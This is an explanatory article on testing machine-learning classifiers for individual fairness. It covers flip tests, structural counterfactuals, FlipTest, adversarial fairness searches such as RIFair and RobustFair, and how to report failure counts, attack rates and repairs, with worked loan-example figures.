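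In the loan example, the estimated gap between groups can be too large or too small. Suppose the groups are the same size and the tester uses p to guess who belongs to group A. If the classifier adds 0.4 for p, the estimated groups differ by 0.4 at equal incomes and savings, but the real groups differ by only 0.32. If it adds 0.4 for actual membership of group A, the real gap is 0.4 and the estimated gap is 0.32. A tester who has to rely on estimated groups should therefore find out whether the classifier uses the same features as the estimates.

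## Letting the effects of the sensitive feature change too

A paired test can detect unfair treatment by a model that never sees the sensitive feature, but only if the two records also differ in the features it influences. Suppose a bank's model uses only salary and account balance, and women earn less because employers have kept them out of better-paid jobs. The tester compares a woman with the man she might have been, who would earn more, rather than with a man who has her salary. This hypothetical man's record is called a structural counterfactual. To build it, the tester changes the sensitive feature and then uses a causal model, a set of equations describing how features influence each other, to work out how the other features would change.

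### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here A is the sensitive feature, X is the other recorded features, U is the person's unobserved traits, and Ŷ is the prediction. A←a′ means setting A to a′ and recalculating everything that depends on it. Both sides start from the same recorded facts, so the equation compares two versions of one person.

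Alvarez and Ruggieri give an example in the 2025 version of *Counterfactual Situation Testing*. They simulate a bank's applicants, with equations that penalize women in both salary and balance. With each penalty set to its average, the equations are

salary = u1 − 15,000·a

balance = 0.3·salary + u2 − 1,200·a,

where a is 1 for women and 0 for men, and u1 and u2 stand for everything else that affects an applicant's finances. A woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048 applies for a loan. Building her structural counterfactual takes three steps:

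1. Infer her unobserved traits. Her salary implies that u1 = 35,000 + 15,000 = 50,000. Her balance implies that u2 = 7,048 − 10,500 + 1,200 = −2,252.
2. Set a to 0.
3. Recompute what depends on a. The salary becomes 50,000, and the balance becomes 15,000 − 2,252 = 12,748.

Kusner and colleagues call these steps abduction, action and prediction. Alvarez and Ruggieri give different figures for the man, $50,796 and $13,852, probably because they estimated the penalties from the simulated data. They also give the woman's balance as $7,948 in one place, which would explain most of the difference in his balance. The tester therefore compares the woman with a man who earns about $15,000 more and has nearly twice her balance.

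The simulated bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance exceeds 225,000. She scores 70,240, while he scores 113,740 with the averages above, or 120,056 with the published figures. The bank refuses both, so its decision is counterfactually fair to her, even though her sex lowered her score by more than 40,000 points.

### When the two tests disagree

Take a linear score s = w·x + u·a, and suppose the causal model changes the non-sensitive features by m when a goes from 0 to 1. The flip test measures a gap of u. The structural counterfactual measures a gap of

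u + w·m.

For the bank, u is 0 and w·m is −15,000 − 5·(4,500 + 1,200) = −43,500. The bank could close the counterfactual gap by adding 43,500 points to every woman's score, but it would then fail the flip test. A linear score can satisfy both tests only if u = 0 and the effects in w·m add up to 0.

Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer with the same problem. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it overcharges that group, even though its prices pass every flip test. In a linear model, the insurer can fix this by adding race as an input, because it can then work out how aggressive a driver is from color and race together. Its prices are then counterfactually fair, but two owners of identical red cars pay different amounts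 if their races differ.

A model is also counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the sensitive feature doesn't influence. Kusner and colleagues admit that many problems have few such features, if any.

### Assumptions that data can't check

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on records of 21,790 law students. They believed that race and sex had affected both entrance scores and college grades, so they couldn't use those scores and grades directly. One of their models instead used how far each student's scores and grades were above or below the level predicted from race and sex. Its typical error in predicting first-year law grades was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the features. Some of that lost accuracy may not matter, because the law grades may have been biased too.

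This calculation treats the whole average difference between groups as an effect of race or sex. It also assumes that a student who is slightly below average in one group would have been slightly below average in the other. Kusner and colleagues warn that such assumptions generally can't be falsified, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

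The woman at the bank shows how much this can matter. Her salary is $50,000 below the simulated women's average of $85,000, so the equations give her male counterpart a salary of $50,000, which is the same distance below the men's average of $100,000. If salaries are spread symmetrically around those averages, an equation that placed him $50,000 above the men's average would fit the data equally well, so the only reason to reject it is that it is implausible. A more reasonable alternative is that being a woman reduces salary by 15% rather than by a fixed $15,000. That would also match both averages, but her counterpart would earn about $41,000.

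### Counting cases around the counterfactual

Alvarez and Ruggieri combine structural counterfactuals with situation testing, which compares a complainant with the most similar women and men in the data. They keep the group of women closest to her, but look for the men closest to her structural counterfactual. If pc is the share of the women refused and pt is the share of the men refused, they flag a case when pc − pt is above a chosen limit, which they set at 0 in their experiments. They call the case significant if the lower end of a 95% interval,

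(pc − pt) − 1.645·√((pc(1 − pc) + pt(1 − pt)) / k),

is also above that limit, where k is the number of people in each group.

For instance, if the bank refused 12 of 15 women and 3 of 15 men, the difference is 0.60 and the lower end is about 0.36. If it refused all 15 women and no men, the formula puts the lower end at exactly 1, even though 30 people are too few to remove all doubt. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention that exact methods exist for small samples, and a tester with groups of 15 should probably use one. Because Alvarez and Ruggieri test every woman in the data separately, some significant results could also arise by chance.

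The table shows how many people they flagged with groups of 15, with the significant cases in parentheses.

| Data and sensitive feature | Men or white people matched to the complainant's own record | Matched to her or his structural counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated loans, sex | 55 (44) | 288 (272) |
| Law school, race | 33 (28) | 256 (244) |
| Law school, sex | 77 (57) | 78 (43) |

The simulated bank doesn't use sex, so no exactly matched pair could fail the test. The 55 cases in the first row must come from imperfect matching. On average, the women in those comparisons score about 224,800 and the men about 227,900, on either side of the 225,000 threshold. A tester who sees only recorded decisions could easily mistake these failures for bias against women.

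In the 233 cases that only the structural counterfactuals found, the bank refused 92% of the women in the comparisons and 99% of the men with similar finances, but only 5% of the men who resembled the women's counterfactuals. These cases therefore show the effect of the pay gap that Alvarez and Ruggieri built into the simulation. They acknowledge that the test may seem like a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it assumes that sex lowers salaries and then finds that a rule based on salaries disadvantages women. They reply that the result is only initial evidence of indirect discrimination, and that the bank can still try to justify using salary.

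In the law school rows, the number of cases depends heavily on the causal model. The admission rule, which Alvarez and Ruggieri invented, uses only college grades and test scores. Changing race in the causal model changes those scores considerably and raises the number of cases almost eightfold, while changing sex barely affects either.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested race and sex together. Only eight non-white women had both a case on race and a separate case on sex, but 130 had a case when the test treated being a non-white woman as a single feature. For most of the 130, race alone would have been enough for a case and sex alone made little difference, so they would lose a claim that required proof of both.

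### Matching people without a causal model

Black and colleagues' FlipTest lets other features change without specifying what causes what. It pairs each woman with a different man so that the sum of squared distances between partners is as small as possible, a kind of matching called optimal transport. Suppose three women earn 40, 50 and 60, and three men earn 50, 60 and 70, all in thousands of dollars. Pairing them in order of income gives a sum of 3 × 10² = 300. Pairing the people who earn the same, and leaving the woman on 40 with the man on 70, gives 30² = 900. FlipTest therefore pairs them in order, and each woman's partner earns 10 more than she does, much as in a causal model with a fixed income penalty for women.

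With plain distances, both pairings would have a cost of 30. The choice of cost function can therefore determine whether a woman is paired with someone who earns the same salary or a higher one, and the tester has to defend that choice instead of a causal model.

Black and colleagues used the law school data to compare FlipTest with Kusner and colleagues' causal model. For a classifier predicting whether students would finish in the top half of their class, the causal model found 811 people whose counterparts received a better prediction, and FlipTest found 835. Neither method found anyone whose counterpart received a worse prediction. This agreement is encouraging, but the classifier also used race directly, so a plain flip test might have found some of the same people.

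FlipTest can also help identify a proxy that nobody suspected. Black and colleagues built a policing model that used age and drug arrests but not race, and deliberately gave drug arrests too much weight. Of the 3,683 Black people the model marked as high risk, 1,290 had white counterparts whom it marked as low risk. Only four Black people marked as low risk had white counterparts marked as high risk. Drug arrests were the feature that differed most between the 1,290 and their counterparts. Approximate matching can cause some disagreement, but when Black and colleagues matched two identical groups, the outcome changed for only about 3% of people.

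### Adversarial searches around a structural counterfactual

Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, add a search for small changes. They first build a person's structural counterfactual for each value of the sensitive feature, which they call a twin. The search then covers a small region around every twin:

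B(v) = ⋃ₛ B⁺(vₛ),

where vₛ is the twin of record v with sensitive value s, and B⁺ contains the permitted changes to the continuous features. Ehyaei and colleagues make these changes to the unobserved traits and recalculate the record, so a change that raises the salary also raises the balance.

They measure the share of records v for which at least one point in B(v) receives a different outcome from v. On the Adult data, training a network to avoid such differences reduced this share from 21% to 7% and accuracy from 80% to 78%. On COMPAS, the share fell from 21% to 6% and accuracy from 68% to 63%. The improvement came from the twins. On Adult, the share of people whose unchanged twin received a different outcome fell from 18% to 3%, while the share for whom small changes could flip the outcome rose from 4% to 5%.

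The search compares an unchanged record with a changed twin, so a failure may come from the change alone, as with separate perturbations. A tester can avoid this by adding the same amount to both people's unobserved traits. In the loan example, adding 50,000 to u1 for both gives the woman a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $22,048, and the man a salary of $100,000 and a balance of $27,748. Their scores are 195,240 and 238,740, so the bank now refuses her and approves him. This change is far larger than Ehyaei and colleagues would allow, but it shows that shared changes can also reveal failures when the effects of sex are allowed to change. The two records no longer have the same non-sensitive features, so the tester must accept the causal model to attribute the refusal to sex.

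### Whether race or sex can change on its own

Some critics object to both kinds of comparison. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues against detecting discrimination by imagining a change of race in otherwise identical people. On her account, calling an act discriminatory both describes it and condemns it. To apply the word, people need two things that a measured difference in outcomes does not provide: knowledge of which social practices make up the category of race, and a moral theory of fair treatment given those practices.

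In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a similar argument against causal models. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The rates within departments were roughly equal, and the overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. The usual causal model has arrows from sex to department choice, from sex to admission, and from department choice to admission. To isolate the direct effect of sex, an analyst imagines everyone applying to the same department and changes only the sex on the form.

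Letting the effects of the sensitive feature change too requires modularity, the assumption that an analyst can alter one causal link without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex, such as department choice, are part of what it means socially to be a woman, rather than effects of a separate trait. If so, an analyst who removes them is no longer studying sex discrimination.

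Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that critics overlook an advantage of structural counterfactuals, which change the other features along with sex or race. Changing those features too answers the complaint that a matched pair leaves out the pay gap, but it doesn't answer the argument about modularity, because a structural counterfactual also starts by changing sex as a separate variable.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what a tester changes when changing someone's race. They think a tester could easily swap race only if it were a biological attribute, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. Some philosophers instead deny that races exist, and others regard them as products of history and power. Kasirzadeh and Smart also point out that "if Nora had not been Latina" could describe many alternative Noras, and the answer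 may depend on which one the tester considers most similar to the real Nora.

Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness holds constant only what doesn't depend on race, though Kasirzadeh and Smart describe it as holding everything constant except race. Kasirzadeh and Smart have a better objection to the actual definition, which is that a tester may not know what depends on race. They don't reject every use of counterfactuals, but they want designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and what they lose by representing race as one variable.

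### What a comparison with fixed features isolates

Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. A researcher can run an experiment by changing the name on a job application, which changes how an employer perceives the applicant's race. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists changing perceived race as one of three common answers to the problem of treating race as a cause. The other two are changing particular components of race and rejecting such methods, as Kohler-Hausmann does.

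The defense is even simpler for software, because a tester can change a single entry in the record a classifier receives. If the classifier approves (50, 20, 0) and refuses (50, 20, 1), the entry for sex made the difference. The tester doesn't need to decide what sex is, imagine a woman living as a man, or know why women earn less. An employer or a bank can run the same test and should get the same answer, whereas two experts with different causal models may disagree about the same applicant.

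This defense also matches one way courts have framed the question. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory behind causal models, supports his account of discrimination with a US employment case. The court framed the question as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else had been the same.

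But the defense establishes less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It shows that the software responds to an entry, but someone still has to argue that the response is discrimination, or that the lack of one rules discrimination out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question a similar step in social science, where researchers often equate the effect of perceived race with the legal category of disparate treatment. The Berkeley example shows why the lack of a response may not rule out discrimination. Suppose a university gave some departments fewer places because women favored them. Each department could treat men and women identically, and a test that held the department constant would find nothing, even though the university had taken sex into account when it allocated the places.

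The modularity argument seems weaker as an objection to testing software. Even if being steered toward certain subjects is part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, individual women still apply to every department, and the admissions software has to process each application. Whether it reads the entry for sex is a factual question that doesn't depend on a theory of gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept this and still say that the answer leaves most of the moral question open.

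### Features shaped by past discrimination

The hardest case for fixed features is a qualification that results from discrimination. Suppose an employer refused for years to promote women, and now uses software that selects executives by their years in management. The software treats a man and a woman with ten years each the same way, so it passes every flip test, even though few women have ten years because the employer wouldn't promote them. The test covers only the employer's latest decision and misses its earlier refusals to promote women, although supporters of fixed features say that it isolates what the decision-maker did.

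The argument for fixed features would be stronger if a different employer had held the women back, because the new employer wouldn't have caused their lack of experience and the job may really require it. One could still object to a system in which each employer relies on the last one's discrimination, but that discrimination wouldn't have begun with the new employer's software.

A difficult case for structural counterfactuals comes from Kusner and colleagues, who imagine a prejudiced employer that turns away qualified people from one group, some of whom then can't repay their loans. A lender that predicted every default perfectly would not be counterfactually fair, because some of the defaults would not have happened without the prejudice. Kusner and colleagues accept this conclusion and would base decisions on traits that the sensitive feature didn't affect. The lender would then approve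 some people who will default, which can harm the borrower as well as the lender. Compensation from the employer might help these people more than a loan they can't repay.

Black and colleagues suggest deciding for each feature whether to compare people who have the same value of it. In one of their simulations, two groups differ only in how many prior arrests people have, and the model rates people by that number. FlipTest compares people with one arrest in one group to people with two to four in the other, and finds 2,572 failures among 10,000 people. Comparing people with the same number of arrests would attribute the difference to the arrests. Black and colleagues think this comparison makes sense if arrests strongly predict new offenses, but that a similar one is hard to justify for a feature unrelated to crime. Even strong prediction may not justify it if the police arrest one group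 more often for the same behavior.

Path-specific methods put such decisions into the causal model. As another essay in Phenomenal World explains, the analyst changes race in the model but lets its effects continue only along the paths that count as fair. The effects along the remaining paths count as discrimination. For Alvarez and Ruggieri's bank, the gap between the woman and her counterpart then depends on which effects the tester objects to:

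| Effects of sex that the tester counts as unfair | Gap in the score |
|---|---|
| Only a direct use of sex by the bank | 0 |
| Also the direct penalty on her balance | 6,000 |
| Also the penalty on her salary, and its effect on her balance | 43,500 |

The bank's rule is the same in every row. The first row needs no causal model, and the others are only as reliable as the equations behind them. A tester who uses those equations should publish them, along with the reasons for counting each effect as fair or unfair.

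## Counting failures and reporting them

The bank's search may find thousands of discriminatory pairs. Each one proves that the classifier can treat two people differently because of the sensitive feature, but the number of pairs doesn't show how many real applicants this affects.

### Counts, attack rates and sampling estimates

The small loan classifier adds 0.4 points for one group and approves scores of at least 5. Suppose 1,000 real applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, before any points for their group. The flip test fails for the 40 whose scores are between 4.6 and 5. A search that can change income and savings by up to 0.25 each, in both records, can make the pair fail for 190 applicants. If it saves 100 failing versions of each of those applicants, it will count 19,000 discriminatory pairs.

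| Kind of number | Loan example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Count of discovered pairs | 19,000 | Such pairs exist |
| Attack rate | 190 of 1,000 (19%) | How many tested records this search can make fail with the permitted changes |
| Sampling estimate | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | How many people in the sampled population fail as they are |

A search that ran twice as long might find 38,000 pairs in the same classifier. Published counts also vary with the tool used. Akash and colleagues report that, in one network trained on the Adult data, Themis found 7,173 discriminatory cases, a genetic search called ExpGA found 26,647, and LIMI found 38,049.

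The share of generated records that fail isn't an attack rate either, because one starting record can produce many others. RobustFair generated about 14,200 records from 100 in the Adult data, and 67% of them were discriminatory. ADF generated about 2,400 from the same number, and 88% were discriminatory. Li and colleagues could therefore rank RobustFair first by count, although ADF had the higher share. Neither the count nor the share shows how many of the 100 people were affected.

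In *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026) note that tools of this kind typically report that discriminatory cases exist but don't test whether differences between groups are statistically significant.

Random sampling can estimate how common failures are, but it easily misses rare ones. Huang and colleagues drew 100 random records from a dataset, changed each person's sensitive feature to a random value, and repeated this for 100 rounds. This method missed age discrimination that a search later found in four bank marketing networks. With no failures in 10,000 draws, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, or about 14 of the dataset's 45,211 records if changing those people's ages to any other age changed their outcomes. If only one of 76 other ages changes someone's outcome, a single random change will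 reveal it about 1.3% of the time.

Searches also miss failures. For one German credit network, sampling found no failures, and one of Huang and colleagues' tools found none after trying 1,500 starting records over more than 14 hours. The solver-based tool Fairify found a failing pair.

### A score that isn't a change in outcome

Reports also need to define "discriminatory." *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) presents a code-editor extension that trains its own small network on a dataset and tests that network. The paper reports that 96% of 500 sampled Adult records and all 200 sampled German credit records were discriminatory.

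Their tool averages the predicted probability over all versions of a record and calculates the entropy of that average, p:

−p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p).

It calls the record discriminatory if the result is above 0.1 bits. But suppose the network gives someone a 65% chance of a loan whatever their age and sex. The average is 0.65 and the entropy is 0.93 bits, so the record counts as discriminatory even though age and sex have no effect. The entropy exceeds the threshold for any average between about 0.013 and 0.987.

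This probably explains the German credit result. The mean entropy there was 0.935 bits, but the lowest probability among a record's versions was 80% or less of the highest in only 3.5% of records. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari take the Adult figure to mean that the prediction changes for nearly every individual, but this score can't establish that. Counting changed outcomes directly would have been simpler and easier to interpret.

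### Four outcomes

If the tester knows the correct decision for a record, the record's test result is one of four outcomes. The result is "equal" if the classifier gives the same decision to every version of the record, with every combination of sensitive values.

| | Same decision for every version | Different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the original record | Correct and equal | Correct but biased |
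| Incorrect for the original record | Incorrect but equal | Incorrect and biased |

RobustFair's names for these are true fair, true biased, false fair and false biased. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) call a change to a record benign if it leads to a correct and equal outcome, and adversarial if it leads to any of the other three. Their paper, *The Double-Edged Sword of Input Perturbations to Robust Accurate Fairness*, is an early version of the RIFair paper.

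A report that gives only accuracy or only fairness omits one kind of failure. As Li and colleagues point out, a model that gives everybody the same prediction would satisfy any fairness criterion but be useless.

Across four datasets, RobustFair generated an average of about 7,700 failing records per dataset. Roughly 4,000 of these were classified correctly but with bias, so an accuracy test would have missed them. A fairness test would have missed the 1,800 that were classified incorrectly but in the same way as similar people.

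A tester can calculate all four shares from the accuracy, the share of equal outcomes, and the share that are both correct and equal. For the original models in the RobustFair experiments, these were 88.4%, 79.3% and 73.0%. Subtracting 73.0% from each of the other two gives 15.4% correct but biased and 6.3% incorrect but equal, which leaves 5.3% incorrect and biased. So 27% of records failed in some way. A tester who reports an attack rate that counts incorrect or unfair outcomes should also report the rate before the search, or readers may attribute existing failures to the search.

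### Why the two versions of RIFair give such different rates

Li and colleagues tested seven models with the version of RIFair that makes the same changes to both records. On average, the search produced an incorrect or unfair outcome for 73.5% of records. The rate ranged from 22.9% for BERT to 99.5% for Wide and Deep, a network that combines a linear model with a deep one.

The version presented at KDD in 2026 seems much more reassuring. Li and colleagues adapted the fairness searches ADF and MAFT to text and ran them on four language models, which resisted in about 97% of cases. But almost everything about the two experiments differs:

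| | Shared-change RIFair | Fairness searches in the KDD version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, from Wide and Deep to BERT | BERT and three similar text models |
| Data | Records about people, including written descriptions | Biographies, online comments, film reviews, and census records written out as text |
| Permitted edits | Any value within set bounds or from a prepared list | Substitutes that pass a test of equivalent meaning |
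| Search budget | A fixed number of rounds, with one feature replaced in each | The 20 most influential words in each text |
| What counts as a failure | An incorrect or unfair outcome | An unfair outcome |
| Failure rate | 73.5% | About 3% |

Much of the gap comes from the definition of failure alone, so it doesn't show that newer models are 25 times fairer. When the KDD version also counted incorrect outcomes and let RIFair change the two texts separately, the average failure rate was 41%. BERT's rate was also 41%, higher than the 22.9% in the earlier experiment even though the rule about meaning was stricter. Different data or changing the texts separately could explain the increase.

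An attack rate is also only a lower bound on what a better search could achieve. In the shared-change experiments, a search aimed at accuracy alone succeeded on 26.6% of BERT's records, compared with 22.9% for RIFair, even though RIFair counts every incorrect outcome as a failure. If both searches used the same records and edits, RIFair must have missed some failures.

The permitted edits are the hardest part of a report for readers to guess. "The search broke 70% of records" could mean that the tester swapped "USA" for "United States" or replaced people's ages with nonsense. Even loosening the rule for choosing synonyms raised RIFair's failure rate on the Adult data.

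The choice of measure can change which model looks best, even within one experiment. In the KDD version, DistilBERT best resisted a search for wrong answers, BERT best resisted the fairness searches, and DeBERTa had the best combined score. But all four models scored between 97.1% and 97.7% on fairness, which is too small a difference for a developer to use in choosing between them.

### Changing the test set instead of the model

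A tester can also make a model look better without improving it. Li and colleagues replaced selected items in a test set with altered versions and left the model unchanged. Its measured accuracy rose from 84.4% to 99.98%, while the share of items with equal outcomes fell from 95.3% to 83.7%. Reporting only accuracy would have made the model look almost perfect. The model had misclassified 15.6% of the original items, so replacing fewer than one in six would have been enough to raise accuracy this much.

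RIFair's search for correct but biased outcomes suits this purpose, because it moves the original record toward the correct answer and its partner toward the wrong one. A dishonest tester might also be able to raise both scores. In the early version of the paper, Li and colleagues applied benign changes to adversarial records and made 58.4% of them correct and equal. They present this as a way to correct a model's predictions. But the method chooses changes by measuring the distance from the correct answer, so a tester with an answer key can use it, while a bank assessing a new customer can't.

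The loan classifier would also pass every test described above if the tester included only applicants who score below 3 or above 7. This method is simpler because nobody has to alter a record, and it could happen by accident, for example if a bank tested only customers whose loans it had easily approved.

To prevent this, the tester should choose the records and search settings before seeing any results, and keep an unaltered copy of the test set. An outside auditor should choose the records independently of the company that built the model. Results for altered records should go in a separate column beside those for the originals.

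### Repairing the model and testing it again

Developers often repair a model by adding the failures they find to its training data with corrected labels. For the KDD version, Li and colleagues generated failures from 1,000 training biographies, retrained four models, and attacked them again with RIFair using test biographies.

| Failure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but biased | 25.9% | 13.5% |
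| Incorrect but equal | 42.9% | 30.6% |
| Incorrect and biased | 31.5% | 15.5% |

What the models learned carried over to new biographies. It is less clear whether it carries over to other attacks, because the same search produced both the training cases and the test cases. The search also changed the two texts separately, so the models may have become less sensitive to wording in general rather than to sex. The comparison doesn't include accuracy on unaltered biographies, so we can't tell whether the repair reduced it.

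*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022), which introduced ExpGA, reports that retraining fixed more than 97% of the discriminatory cases. This more impressive figure has the same problem, because ExpGA generated both those cases and the ones used for retraining.

Li and colleagues provide a better comparison in the RobustFair paper. They retrained models on cases from several searches and judged them all by the same measures, averaged over four datasets. The table gives the share of records with each outcome. (The last three columns follow from the published accuracy and fairness figures.)

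| Source of the retraining cases | Correct and equal | Correct but biased | Incorrect but equal | Incorrect and biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 73.0% | 15.4% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| EIDIG | 68.2% | 19.1% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| ADF | 74.1% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 5.2% |
| RobustFair | 80.2% | 7.1% | 8.8% | 3.9% |

Retraining on EIDIG's cases lowered the share of equal outcomes from 79.3% to 74.7%, so training on discriminatory pairs can make a model less fair. Retraining on RobustFair's cases raised the share to 89.0%, but about a quarter of that improvement came from decisions that were equal but wrong, which a fairness score alone would not show.

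One difficulty in retraining on generated cases is choosing labels for people who don't exist. Du and Chen give the invented member of a pair the same label as the member from the dataset, which also copies any prejudice in that label. ADF and EIDIG combine the predictions of several models by voting, and RobustFair estimates the label from the gradient. The invented people also need to resemble real ones. Most of the retrained models in the RobustFair paper did best with a similarity threshold of 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. Xiao and colleagues selected generated cases equal in number to 30% of the original dataset, and concluded that retraining directly on such cases wouldn't make models fairer on the credit data.

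Akash and colleagues found other failed repairs. Retraining one Adult network on ExpGA's cases increased the count of discriminatory cases from 20,481 to 24,652. In another network, the count fell from 23,326 to 12,311, but the network no longer correctly identified any high earners, so its F1 score, which measures how well it identifies them, dropped to zero. Its accuracy was still 76%. A model can reach that accuracy by predicting a low income for everyone, since about three quarters of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less.

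Akash and colleagues prefer to leave the model unchanged and learn rules that describe where it discriminates. When a new applicant matches a rule, the system can pass the case to a person. In the hiring program that compares experience with college rank, this reduced failures from 2,250 to 2. However, the rules also flagged 2,670 applicants whom the program had treated equally, so people would have to review about 4,900 cases. The reviewers' decisions could also be biased, so an employer would need to test them.

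Percentage improvements depend on the starting count. For the Adult network from the start of this section, the rules reduced the cases found by Themis, ExpGA and LIMI by 43%, 84% and 88%, respectively, but about the same number of cases remained each time, between 4,111 and 4,294. The percentages differ almost entirely because the tools found different numbers of cases before the rules were applied.

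To find out whether a repair works on new cases, a developer should retrain the model on cases from one search and test it on cases from another, using people whose records were not used in retraining. A random sample of unaltered records should show whether real applicants benefit. The developer should also publish all four outcomes before and after retraining, so that readers can see if the model became fairer by refusing everyone.

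### A checklist for the report

The right-hand column shows what the bank could write about the small loan classifier, assuming that it drew its 1,000 applicants at random.

| What to report | Loan example |
|---|---|
| Who the tested people are and how the tester chose them | 1,000 random applications from last year, chosen before testing |
| Sensitive features, and which values the test tried | Group, both values |
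| Non-sensitive features, including known proxies | Income and savings, both of which may differ between groups |
| Pairs that the tester dropped or repaired | None |
| What counts as a failure | The bank approves one member of the pair and refuses the other |
| Result before any search, with its margin of error | 40 of 1,000 fail (4%, with a 95% interval of 2.8% to 5.2%) |
| Permitted edits, and whether both records receive the same ones | Income and savings change by up to 0.25 each, identically in both records |
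| Search method and budget | The tool, its version, its starting records and the number of attempts for each |
| Attack rate per tested record | 190 of 1,000 (19%) |
| Direction of the failures | The applicant with a = 0 is the one refused in every failing pair |
| The four outcomes, if the correct decisions are known | Unavailable for past refusals, because nobody knows who would have repaid |
| Random variation and, for text, a comparison with paraphrases | None, since the classifier always gives the same answer and reads only numbers |
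| Comparison of real groups, to look for the effects of proxies | Approval rates for each group, overall and among people with similar finances |
| Results after any repair | The same search, a different search, and a new sample of applicants |
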